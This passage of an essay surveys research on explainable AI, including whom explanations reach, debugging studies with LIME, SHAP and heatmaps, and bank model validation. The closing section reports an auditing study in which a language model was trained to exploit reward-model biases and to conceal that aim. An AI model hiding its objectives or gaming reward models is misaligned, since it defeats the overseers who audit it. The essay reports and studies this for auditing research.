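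There is some evidence of the same gap for standard formats. Chromik and others, in a study that Rong and colleagues also review, looked at feature attributions including SHAP. People who saw them thought they understood the model, but became less confident once they had to apply what they had learned. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. It might also mislead developers who ask a few users whether a chart is clear and get a sincere yes.

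### Readers with and without AI training

The charge assumes that people who know AI see explanations differently from people who don't. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers of similar age and education who knew nothing about AI or programming.

All participants watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves and differed only in how they commented on them. One gave reasons in plain English. Another only announced its moves, as in "I will move right". The third displayed unlabeled numbers. These were Q-values, the program's estimates of how good each available action was, but the researchers didn't tell participants this.

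Overall, people ranked the robot that gave reasons highest. The AI students and laypeople disagreed about the other two. The students had about twice the laypeople's odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher, while the laypeople had about twice the students' odds of favouring the robot that announced its moves. The students said the numbers were harder to understand than the announcements, but they still judged the robot with numbers to be the more intelligent of the two. Many thought they could use the numbers to debug it, although the numbers could not show why the program preferred one action to another.

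Some laypeople were also impressed, but for a different reason. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". The laypeople showed no significant preference for real reasons over bare announcements on four of the five qualities on which they ranked the robots. This resembles the result with placebic explanations, though people took no test here.

Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to testing the weakest premise of the charge, that experts misjudge what other people will understand. It shows that people with AI training value numbers more than other people do, even numbers they can't interpret. If the students go on to design explanations to their own taste, they may well include too many numbers. But Ehsan and colleagues did not ask the students to predict what laypeople would prefer, and the students might have got it right. The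 students were also undergraduates, not working researchers, and unlabelled Q-values are much less helpful than a labelled SHAP table.

### Deciding about loans

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each decide on eight loan applications, as a loan officer would. They compared decisions made without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus one of four kinds of explanation: similar past cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals.

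Feature attributions did not make people more accurate than the other kinds of assistance, but counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals relied on it more and found the task less demanding. Yet participants rated counterfactuals as less understandable, so a developer who chose a format by asking users which was clearest would have rejected the one that improved accuracy.

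Delaney and colleagues review several other experiments with counterfactuals, which had less encouraging results. Warren and others did find that counterfactuals helped people understand an app that gave advice about drink-driving, more than causal explanations did. But van der Waa and others found that counterfactuals taught people nothing measurable about insulin doses for diabetes, and that people followed the dosing advice they were given even when it was wrong. In another experiment, people took longer and made more mistakes on questions that involved counterfactuals.

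Delaney and colleagues suspected that part of the problem was the algorithms' criteria for a good counterfactual, so they asked people to create counterfactuals themselves. In the main experiment, 42 participants saw handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 classified as a 3, and edited the pixels to help it give the right answer. Four standard algorithms produced counterfactuals for the same images.

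People made larger changes than the algorithms did, turning the ambiguous digit into something closer to a typical 5. In the loan example, a person might describe an applicant with a decent income and a clean record, while an algorithm would search for the smallest change that raises the score above 0.

This result supports the charge, because the algorithms' inventors had preferred small changes mostly on intuition. But I would not apply it to loans. Someone tidying up a badly drawn 5 has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works, but a refused applicant does, because every change takes effort or money, and he may not care whether he resembles a typical borrower.

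### Technical formats that did help

Some technical formats have helped people who are not AI experts, which contradicts any claim that these formats are useless to outsiders. In the studies that Rong and colleagues review, highlighting the words that influenced a model often improved people's decisions about texts. One question-answering experiment found that novices benefited from this kind of explanation, while experts gained more from examples. Wang and Yin also found benefits from feature importance, as did Alqaraawi and others from saliency maps.

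There were about as many failures, however. Other feature-based explanations in the same review made no significant difference to joint performance, and in one text classification task, highlighting the important words lowered trust and satisfaction. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which explanations improved performance overall, but they note that the effect seems to depend on the format, the task and the user. In medicine, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues still considered the practical value of XAI unproven in 2025.

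The most impressive success was in a factory, where Senoner and others gave quality inspectors heatmaps over images of circuit boards, showing where the model detected possible faults. Truss and colleagues report that the inspectors' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) rose from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. The inspectors caught 93 per cent of the defects instead of 82, and were no slower. In the same research, saliency maps also improved performance in a medical imaging task.

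This is close to what a defender of the field needs, because the heatmap is a technical format, the inspectors were end users, and the researchers measured how well they did their job rather than how they felt about it. The team had chosen the heatmap for a task that suited it, so the benefit was not quite accidental. An inspector mainly needs to know where to look, and can then check the component herself. The refused man who reads "missed payments −1.2" has nothing comparable to check, so the inspectors' success is only weak evidence that a SHAP table would help him.

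## Interviews on who uses explanations in working organisations

Experiments can't show whether loan officers or applicants ever see an explanation in ordinary life, because the researcher gives participants one. Researchers have mostly tried to find out by interviewing people at the organisations that run the models. In the best-known attempt, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) spoke to about fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations went mainly to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug their own models.

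### What the organisations reported

About twenty of the fifty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explainability tools. The interviewers asked what was hard about their work and whether explanations would help. Most struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One had a model with 60 features and wondered whether five would do just as well. Others wanted to know when incoming data had drifted from the training data, or needed evidence for the internal teams that audit every model at a financial firm. Some also wanted to explain decisions, such as underwriting decisions, to customers.

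The other thirty or so came from about twenty organisations, and the interviewers asked them which explanations they used, who received them and in what setting. Around half were research scientists or engineers and a third were executives. The rest were professors, who described consulting they had done for companies. Feature attribution was by far the most common format, usually with SHAP or a close relative. Bhatt and colleagues tabulated eight of the uses they heard about:

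| What the model did | Explanation | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Assessed insurance risk | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Flagged malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Guided cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Detected smiles | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Judged the sentiment of posts | Feature attribution | Quality assurance engineers |
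| Checked Medicare applications | Counterfactual | Engineers |
| Detected objects in images | Adversarial perturbation | Quality assurance engineers |

(An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes the model get it wrong. The engineers in the last row used it to measure how easily someone could sneak a violent picture past a filter.)

Engineers received the explanation in five of the eight cases, and the people affected by the decision received it in none. Bhatt and colleagues chose these cases as examples, so five in eight is not an estimate for industry as a whole. But they also report that most of the organisations used explanations only for their own engineers and scientists.

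In the oddest case, an organisation wanted to spot errors in people's applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and tell applicants how to correct them. It used counterfactuals, the format that researchers most often recommend for laypeople, but the explanations went to engineers, who could also use the distance between a real application and its altered version to compare how robust their models were.

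### Loan officers are end users too

Bhatt and colleagues present their result as a failure to reach end users, but they use the term inconsistently. In one place they define an end user as someone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which would include a loan officer. Elsewhere they mean the people affected by the decision, and they class loan officers as domain experts.

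This matters a great deal to the charge, because loan officers and content moderators are the kind of user DARPA had in mind, experts in their subject but not in machine learning. By 2020 some of them were getting explanations. Insurance risk analysts are harder to place, because risk analysts elsewhere in the study checked models before release, which is a technical job. So the gap that Bhatt and colleagues found is real, but it is mostly between organisations and affected people, and it is narrower than a reader of the abstract would think.

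The way organisations judged their explanations looks worse for the field. For each of the eight cases, Bhatt and colleagues recorded how the organisation compared candidate explanations, and every criterion was mathematical. The explanations for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators had to satisfy completeness, which means that the contributions add up. SHAP's contributions do so by design, so a SHAP table meets this criterion even if no loan officer can understand it. Experts at some organisations also reviewed the explanations, but none of the listed criteria measured what the recipients understood. This fits the version of the charge in which technical people set the standard, even for explanations meant for others.

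### Why organisations held explanations back

Many organisations said they hoped to explain decisions to the people affected, but gave several reasons for not doing so yet. One was that the explanations often disagreed with domain experts, whose judgement the organisations generally treated as correct. Sometimes they disagreed because the model had learned a spurious correlation, relying on something that merely tends to accompany what it should detect. One company's model for detecting raised cheeks in video of drivers' faces relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. An engineer who discovers this knows what to fix, but a driver would learn only that the system relied on the wrong part of the face.

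An organisation in the insurance industry wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. It used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction, but the calculation was too slow to be practical. When the team ran it anyway, many of the drivers it identified were outliers, so unlike other customers that they affected everyone's premium.

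Counterfactuals had a different problem, because they may describe an altered applicant who could not exist. Three organisations also raised privacy concerns, because outsiders may be able to use explanations to learn about the model or the people in its training data. Many organisations had not settled what explanations were for. One research scientist said that senior people had strongly encouraged explainability, but that it sometimes became a formality.

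These are the reasons people were willing to give an interviewer. Most are technical, which makes withholding explanations sound like a temporary problem. A bank might also not want to tell applicants anything that would help them game its model or dispute a refusal, but its employees have less reason to volunteer that.

At the lenders that one organisation worked with, customer support staff could use SHAP-style figures to tell applicants what had gone into a decision. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of telling an applicant that her age decided 55 per cent of it, and add that applicants did not yet see the explanations themselves. Staff could therefore give the people affected some information, though an applicant cannot change her age.

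### Who was asked, and who was asking

Most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in AI, where three of the study's ten authors had posts. The Partnership's members probably think about explanations more than the average company does. The interviewers had also sought these organisations out to discuss explanations they had deployed. The study is therefore a reasonable guide to who receives explanations in organisations that use them, but not to how many organisations do.

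Some authors also had a commercial interest. Fiddler Labs, which sells software for explaining and monitoring models, employed one of them and led the interviews with data scientists who had no tools. Others worked at IBM and CognitiveScale, which also sold such software. Two authors had helped invent the counterfactual method that the Medicare system was based on.

A firm in this business has a motive to report that data scientists need explanations. It has much less to gain from reporting that current methods are unfit to show customers, so that finding is more credible.

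### A result that both sides can claim

Anyone who agrees with Miller, Howe and Sonenberg can take the interviews as confirmation. More than two years after their paper, organisations said they wanted to explain decisions to the people affected but couldn't. Engineers did find explanations useful, and they have much the same training as the researchers who invented the methods.

A defender of the field can argue that the same engineers are a real audience with a real need. The data scientists without tools support this argument, because debugging was prominent among the things they wanted help with even though they had no explanations to be enthusiastic about.

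The defender is right that a technical audience exists. People in several industries were choosing to use explanations on their own models, and it would be strange to deny that they were legitimate users. Whether they read the explanations correctly is a separate matter. But the existence of these users doesn't refute the charge, because interviews about use cannot show whom the inventors had in mind.

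Convenience may also account for some of the pattern. An engineer can usually run SHAP on her own model without asking anyone, but a bank that wants to show the output to applicants will probably have to involve its lawyers.

### Newsrooms without the tools

*Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) found that engineers mostly weren't using XAI, though one would expect them to use it wherever they build complicated models if they were its natural audience. Kareem and her colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, *Der Spiegel* and the *Los Angeles Times*, about the systems that recommend articles to readers. Seven of the nine organisations personalised at least some recommendations, but none said explicitly that it used explainability algorithms for any purpose.

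The engineers still had to find out why their systems went wrong, and they mostly did it by hand. Some picked a few users and checked what the model had recommended to them. Another team converted all its scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so colleagues could tell a high score from a low one. One interviewee doubted that any method could catch every possible problem, but said it would be great to hear of one.

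Three organisations had built internal dashboards, largely for editors. At one, editors could see which features of an article influenced the model's predictions and why it predicted that a piece would do badly with young readers. At another, editors used a visual tool to catch inappropriate pairings of stories. The recommender there had linked a story about arson at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day, and the editors objected. Editors are end users because they act on the system's recommendations, so these explanations went to the people XAI researchers had supposedly neglected.

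When the interviewers brought up explainable AI, many engineers thought of messages to readers, like those Netflix uses to explain why it suggested a film. Several doubted that readers wanted them. One reported that only one person, a student, had asked how the recommender worked in the first year after launch. Another feared that explanations would invite complaints. A third said the idea came up about twice a year, but only a small group of users would benefit.

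This is almost the reverse of what Cooper described, because the engineers thought first of other people and hardly at all of themselves. But they were largely guessing what those people wanted. One enquiry in a year is weak evidence that readers are indifferent, because they may not know there is anything to ask about.

Kareem and colleagues see their results as similar to those of Bhatt and colleagues, since both studies found that explanations were used internally. The results are only loosely similar, because explanations went mainly to engineers in the earlier study, while the newsrooms gave the dashboards to editors and not to engineers.

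The result also has a weakness, since some interviewees may not have known which tools their teams used. When the interviewers asked a product manager whether the team's engineers used feature attribution for debugging, the manager answered that "they probably use everything". So "none" means only that nobody in the sample reported such a tool. There were also practical reasons to go without one. Most interviewees complained about data and infrastructure, one team had only four people, and some recommenders were so simple that they needed little explaining.

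News organisations may not be unusual in this. In *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023), only one of 42 practitioners reported using explanations in production to make a system more trustworthy. Three distrusted explanation tools because the explanations did not always make sense, and four said it was hard to use the tools to explain predictions to people who did not know machine learning.

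### Banks, regulators and doctors

Finance looks different because regulators with legal authority ask for explanations. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, interviewed 20 people at banks, consultancies and AI vendors between April and November 2025. A manager at one vendor said explainability was "for the regulator mostly". An executive at another vendor, who worked in a market with weaker rules, said regulators there rarely asked how a model worked. If these two are typical, the audience for an explanation depends a good deal on who can demand one.

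Regulators and auditors belong to the technical audience, so this supports the reply to the charge. Other interviews in the same study support the charge. A developer at a bank had built a credit-scoring model that used unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. He showed SHAP plots to the business team, who could not follow them because they were used to the coefficients of older statistical models. He then explained the plots himself, telling the team whether the score rose or fell with a factor, or depended on it in a more complicated way.

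The developer had misjudged his readers, as Miller and colleagues would have predicted, but he found out as soon as he met them and could then correct the mistake. An academic who publishes a method may never meet the people who read its explanations.

One interviewee described using a language model to put SHAP values into plain words, and another insisted on constant manual checks of what such systems produced. Evite and colleagues warn that these accounts can be plausible without being faithful to the model being explained. An interviewee who certifies AI systems described something like the layered explanations that Preece and colleagues had proposed. A customer might be told only that her balance was too low, while developers and auditors could trace the decision back through earlier and more technical steps.

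*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who described interpretability as something that people in different roles negotiate while they develop a model. On that account, an explanation may not have a single recipient. It may start as an engineer's chart, pass through two departments, and reach a customer as one sentence.

In medicine, some of the people who act on models use technical formats directly. *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022) interviewed 26 practitioners in healthcare and policy, all of whom had used methods such as LIME or SHAP in their work. Fourteen were both doctors and researchers, and used explanations to understand models that diagnose diseases from diabetes to rare cancers. This shows that end users can take up these tools. But the interviewers had chosen people who used them regularly, and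 doctors who also do research are not typical doctors and belong to both of the groups that the charge sets apart.

### Has the audience changed?

For *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 AI practitioners at 15 companies. They concluded that developers once used explanations mainly to diagnose their own models, but now care equally about users' trust. They then surveyed 50 other practitioners, whose average agreement with this finding was 4.18 out of 5.

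Two interviewees supply most of the detail. One, who worked on recommendations, said customers feel understood when they see that an app suggested a tea shop because they usually order bubble tea at that hour. The other, who worked on finding security flaws in code, said explanations help programmers tell real flaws from false alarms. Those programmers are end users but also engineers, so this example is little evidence that explanations are spreading beyond technical people.

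The evidence for a change over time is weak. Wang and colleagues relied on earlier work for their account of the past, including the study by Bhatt and colleagues, who had asked different people different questions. The finding they put to survey respondents also combines several claims, so a respondent could agree strongly that explanations help with both debugging and trust without having any view on whether the balance had shifted. Half of the respondents had three years' experience or less, so many could not have compared 2026 with 2020 from memory.

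Other recent work suggests that people who use XAI often have outsiders in mind. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed ten people from industry and five from universities who worked on explaining language models. Thirteen gave reasons to do with justifying a system's outputs, such as winning users' trust or complying with the law, and at least four mentioned debugging. But people can want to reassure users without showing them an explanation. One interviewee spoke of removing a "blockage" by reassuring clients who were afraid of black boxes, which sounds as much about sales as about communication. Eleven of the 15 said the methods they used did not meet their goals.

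Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked most directly who explanations were for. They surveyed 34 people who had used XAI methods in a recent project, about 70 per cent of them academics. Respondents could name more than one audience. Machine learning researchers and practitioners were the most common, named by 21, but 17 respondents named experts in other fields and ten named non-experts. Fifteen of the 34 had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. When asked how they had checked that their explanations were correct, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, and only four mentioned a user study.

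| Study | Whom the researchers asked | Who the explanations were for |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues | About 30 people at organisations that used explanations | Mostly engineers |
| Dhaini and colleagues | 15 specialists in explaining language models | Often users and clients, by intention |
| Evite and colleagues | 20 people in finance | Regulators, auditors and business colleagues |
| Kareem and colleagues | 15 people at nine news organisations | Mostly editors, through dashboards |
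| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 34 users of XAI, mostly academics | Machine learning specialists most often, then other experts |

All 15 people interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues had used SHAP or LIME, while nobody at the nine news organisations studied by Kareem and colleagues reported using either. These results are weak evidence of a trend, or of whether explanations are common, because Dhaini and colleagues recruited people with experience of explaining models, and Kareem and colleagues recruited people who built news recommenders. Interviews are much better at revealing uses and obstacles that nobody had thought to count, such as a developer translating SHAP plots by hand. They probably miss many failures, since people seldom bring up a project that their employer quietly abandoned.

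Almost all the interviewees were also people who build, run or check the models. None of these researchers interviewed people whom a bank had refused. Those people could say whether they had received an explanation and what they made of it, which a data scientist at the bank may not know.

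## Whether technical explanations help engineers and auditors

The defence of the field is that researchers were entitled to build explanations no loan applicant could read, because engineers would use them to find faults in their own models and auditors would use them to check other people's. Engineers in several industries told Bhatt and colleagues in interviews that they used explanations, but this does not show that the explanations helped. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) describes how an engineer might benefit. A developer looks at explanations for a range of decisions, notices that the model relies heavily on biased inputs, and adds constraints to prevent this.

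The defence therefore depends on results. Engineers already have ways to find faults, such as measuring accuracy on fresh data or reading through a model's mistakes. Explanations are worth having if they help people find faults they would otherwise have missed, or find them sooner, without leading them to reject many models that are fine. If explanations don't do this, researchers have failed the audience they were supposedly serving.

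### Cleaning up a text classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a task close to real debugging. They trained a classifier to sort messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. It correctly sorted 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME then showed that the classifier was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group.

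They made a second version by removing many of these words by hand, then tried both versions on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects:

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on accuracy on the held-out messages would have chosen the worse classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers with a basic knowledge of religion both classifiers' explanations for up to six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each, and asked them to choose the better classifier. The workers generally chose correctly, and did best when they saw LIME explanations for a varied set of messages that an algorithm had picked.

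In a second experiment, crowd workers repaired the original classifier by crossing out words that looked irrelevant. Ten people began, five more worked on each of the resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 versions. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed.

These are good results for LIME, and they agree with what Kulesza and colleagues found with their hockey and baseball sorter. They support the defence less well, because the people doing the debugging were not engineers. The task suited them, since anyone can see that "Host" isn't evidence of atheism. Judging whether a lending model should give weight to the age of someone's oldest account takes more knowledge. The choosing experiment also had no group that saw the messages without explanations, so it can't show how much of the workers' success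 came from LIME rather than from reading the messages.

### Wolves in the snow

LIME's best-known test used people closer to the defence's intended audience. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. As they intended, it learned to detect snow. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

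LIME's developers showed ten of an image classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a husky in snow, which the classifier called a wolf, and a wolf without snow, which it called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which kept only the patches of the image that had counted towards the classifier's prediction, and answered the same questions again.

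| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, and LIME very likely contributed to it, but the experiment's design favours LIME in two ways. No group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that worked properly, so a student whom the explanations had made suspicious of every model would have done as well as one who understood them. Engineers need to know how often a tool will lead them to reject a good model, which this experiment could not measure.

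### A fault that nobody planted

Ribeiro and colleagues built their bad classifier on purpose. Sebastian Lapuschkin and others reported a more convincing case in 2019, in a paper on "Clever Hans" predictors, which they named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. They studied a classifier trained on a standard collection of photographs. It was good at recognising horses, but their heatmaps highlighted the bottom corner of some pictures, where there was no horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag there naming their source, and the classifier had learned to use the tag to identify horses.

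They confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer found the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. Measuring accuracy on held-out photographs from the same collection would not have exposed the problem, since those had tags too.

This is the sort of discovery that defenders of technical explanations promise, a real fault in a model that had been performing well. It is also a single success by experts using a heatmap method that some of them had helped to invent. The horse example shows that heatmaps can reveal a hidden shortcut, but not how often they do, or whether an engineer with ordinary time and training would have noticed the corner.

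### Data scientists misread their own tools

In a 2020 study, Harmanpreet Kaur and others watched 11 data scientists use interpretability tools, including SHAP, to look for common problems in a dataset and model, and then surveyed 197 more. They concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

This is probably the most damaging result for the defence, because the people who misread the charts were the technical audience and had training that the loan applicant lacks. It also suggests that researchers can misjudge engineers much as Miller and colleagues thought they misjudged laypeople. The inventor of an attribution method knows what the baseline is and what the numbers add up to, but a data scientist who installs the software may know neither.

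The tools in the study may still have been useful, because a person can misdescribe a chart and still notice that one bar is suspiciously long. But that is a much weaker defence than the claim that engineers could read explanations laypeople could not.

### Which faults appear in a heatmap

Even an expert can't use an explanation to find a fault that the explanation doesn't show. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built models with known faults and checked whether feature attributions revealed them. They mostly used image classifiers and tested up to 15 attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP.

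| Fault | How they created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the background | Put every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Importance on the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped 10 per cent of the training labels | Nearly the same picture as with the right labels |
| Damaged model | Reset the model's weights, one layer at a time from the top | Little change, for some methods |
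| Wrong kind of input | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things | Often a similar picture to the one from the right model |

The bird and dog model had learned the backgrounds, since it could sort empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97 per cent accuracy. Adebayo and colleagues scored each heatmap on its visual similarity to a correct map, with 1 meaning identical. Every method scored at least 0.78 when the correct map was the one the same method drew for the background alone. They also tried a simpler standard, a map with all the importance spread over the background and none on the animal. They describe the evidence from this as similar, but the scores were less consistent, with most methods between 0.44 and 0.70 and two below 0.08.

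Real datasets often contain mislabelled examples, and the heatmaps were little help with them. A picture of a dog produced much the same heatmap whether the training data had labelled it a dog or a bird, with similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. This makes sense because a heatmap shows which parts of the image the model was sensitive to, and the dog is in the same place under either label.

The test with the damaged model extends earlier work by Adebayo and others on saliency maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. One family of methods, which includes guided backpropagation, changes the usual rules for working backwards through a network. Its heatmaps barely changed when the team reset the network's upper layers, so an engineer relying on them could miss that part of her model was broken.

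In the clothing test, the maps for some pairs of models looked alike even though they often ranked the pixels in completely different orders. An engineer comparing two such maps by eye might miss a difference that software comparing the rankings would have detected.

Whether technical explanations help depends on the fault. Heatmaps can expose a shortcut that occupies a particular part of the picture, such as snow or a source tag. They may not reveal other faults, and an engineer can't tell from the heatmap itself that she is using the wrong tool.

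### Quality testers who went by the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues then gave the heatmaps to 54 people, who played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
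|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(The figures are median ratings, and the columns are the three attribution methods.)

People firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but the reasons they gave were overwhelmingly about its predictions. They could see without a heatmap that it had the breed wrong. The same was true of the damaged model and the one that faced unfamiliar breeds. For the model that relied on the background, the heatmaps did contain evidence of the flaw. Most participants said the highlighted area was not where they had expected, yet they did not clearly reject the model, and some recommended it.

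The abstract's conclusion that people failed to identify defective models using attributions seems a little harsh. With two of the three methods, the median rating fell from 4 for the sound model to 2 for the one that relied on the bamboo in the background, and participants' comments suggest that the heatmaps contributed to the drop. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models, so those participants did not distinguish between them.

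The study had no group without heatmaps, so it didn't measure how much they contributed. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that most people know something about dogs. A tester checking a model that reads X-rays may be unable to tell when a prediction is wrong and have to rely more on the heatmap. The researchers describe the participants as end users with varying knowledge of machine learning, so these results count less against the defence than those of Kaur and others.

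### Faults that nobody is looking for

Everyone who assessed the bird and dog heatmaps by computer already knew that the background was the problem, but engineers usually don't know what they are looking for. A second study by Adebayo and others, published in 2022, tested explanations on shortcuts that the user did not know about beforehand. The methods were ineffective, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur across the background. Some attributions also wrongly suggested that a model was using a shortcut.

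Snow is a comparatively easy case because it is visible, has a name, and sits in one part of the picture. A hospital's scanner might leave a faint texture over every image it produces, and a model could learn to associate that texture with illness because the hospital's patients are usually sicker. The model's heatmap might still be red over the lungs, as a doctor would hope.

Researchers have found it hard to measure how much explanations help with real faults. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), which acknowledges support from the German credit bureau Schufa, warned that existing evaluations might not carry over to practice. It proposed a shared collection of faulty models and misleading datasets for testing explanation methods.

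Some later work tests explanation methods on planted faults without asking anyone to find them. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reuses the planted shortcut from Adebayo and colleagues to check new proxy measures. The measures agreed with a score for how closely each heatmap matched the right answer, and the paper concludes that they can help users select better methods. They may well help, but agreement between two computed scores is not evidence that an engineer will find the fault.

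### What a bank's validators need

Auditors, such as a bank's model validators, have a harder job than engineers in some respects, because they did not build the model and may not be able to see inside it. American banks took guidance from SR 11-7, a letter on managing model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, until US bank regulators replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) now sets out what the regulators consider good practice.

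The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, so supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It divides validation into three kinds of work:

- Conceptual soundness: validators assess the model's design, assumptions and data.
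- Outcomes analysis: they compare its predictions with what later happened, such as whether borrowers repaid.
- Ongoing monitoring: they check that it still works as customers and markets change.

The guidance covers explanations under conceptual soundness. It suggests that for some models, examining the underlying theory may be less practical than other assessments, "such as interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". So a bank may use SHAP or compare its neural network with a simpler model. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed.

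Attributions can give a bank's validators some of what they need. They can show that missed payments raise the estimated risk, as they should, or that an input which ought to be irrelevant has a large effect. LIME and some versions of SHAP need only the model's outputs, so validators can use them even when the vendor who sold the model won't share its code. But attributions can't show whether the loans in the training data resemble the loans the bank will make next year, and they can't replace the repayment records that validators need for outcomes analysis.

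They can also hide a problem from someone who reads the standard summary chart. Take the small lending model from earlier, which approves anyone who scores above 0 and gives the average applicant 0.6. Suppose that it also subtracts 1.5 from anyone who lives in one district, where 2 per cent of applicants live. SHAP gives those applicants −1.47 for their address and gives everyone else +0.03. A summary chart usually ranks inputs by the average size of their attributions, which for the address is

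0.02 × 1.47 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 0.06

Income and missed payments would probably average several times as much, so the address would come at the bottom of the chart. Yet it is enough to get an otherwise average applicant refused. A validator who breaks the figures down by district will find this immediately. One who looks only at the summary could sign off a model that shuts out a neighbourhood. (The example is imaginary, but the arithmetic works the same way for any rare input with a large effect.)

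An auditor checking a vendor's product also has to consider that someone may want to mislead her, a risk that an engineer debugging her own model can ignore. Adebayo and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers manipulated attributions, but they limited their own tests to accidental faults.

None of the experiments described so far included bank validators, so the case for using attributions in validation rests on what attributions could reveal in principle. The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. According to KPMG, the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems.

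### A language model with a secret

The defence is much easier to make for research on language models, where the tools are not presented as being for laypeople. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what happens inside a network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name monitoring and auditing among the field's applications. The people who build the tools are often the ones who use them, and they say so. This openness answers the complaint that XAI papers did not name their audience, but it does not settle whether the tools work.

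Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one of the more realistic tests in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One group at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model with a hidden goal. They first gave it invented documents about 52 odd biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five without being trained to, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models. The group also trained it not to admit this aim.

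Four teams who knew none of this had about three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Two of them could use sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into thousands of "features". A person can interpret many of these features by looking at the texts that activate them.

| Team | Access | Sparse autoencoders | Researcher-hours to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
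| 1 | Model and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Model and training data | No | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | No discovery after more than 70 |

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One, about biases in reward models, led to the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the texts the team had to search. The researcher finished in 90 minutes, before most of the team, who were in California, had woken up. The organisers then split the original team in two so that the others could carry on.

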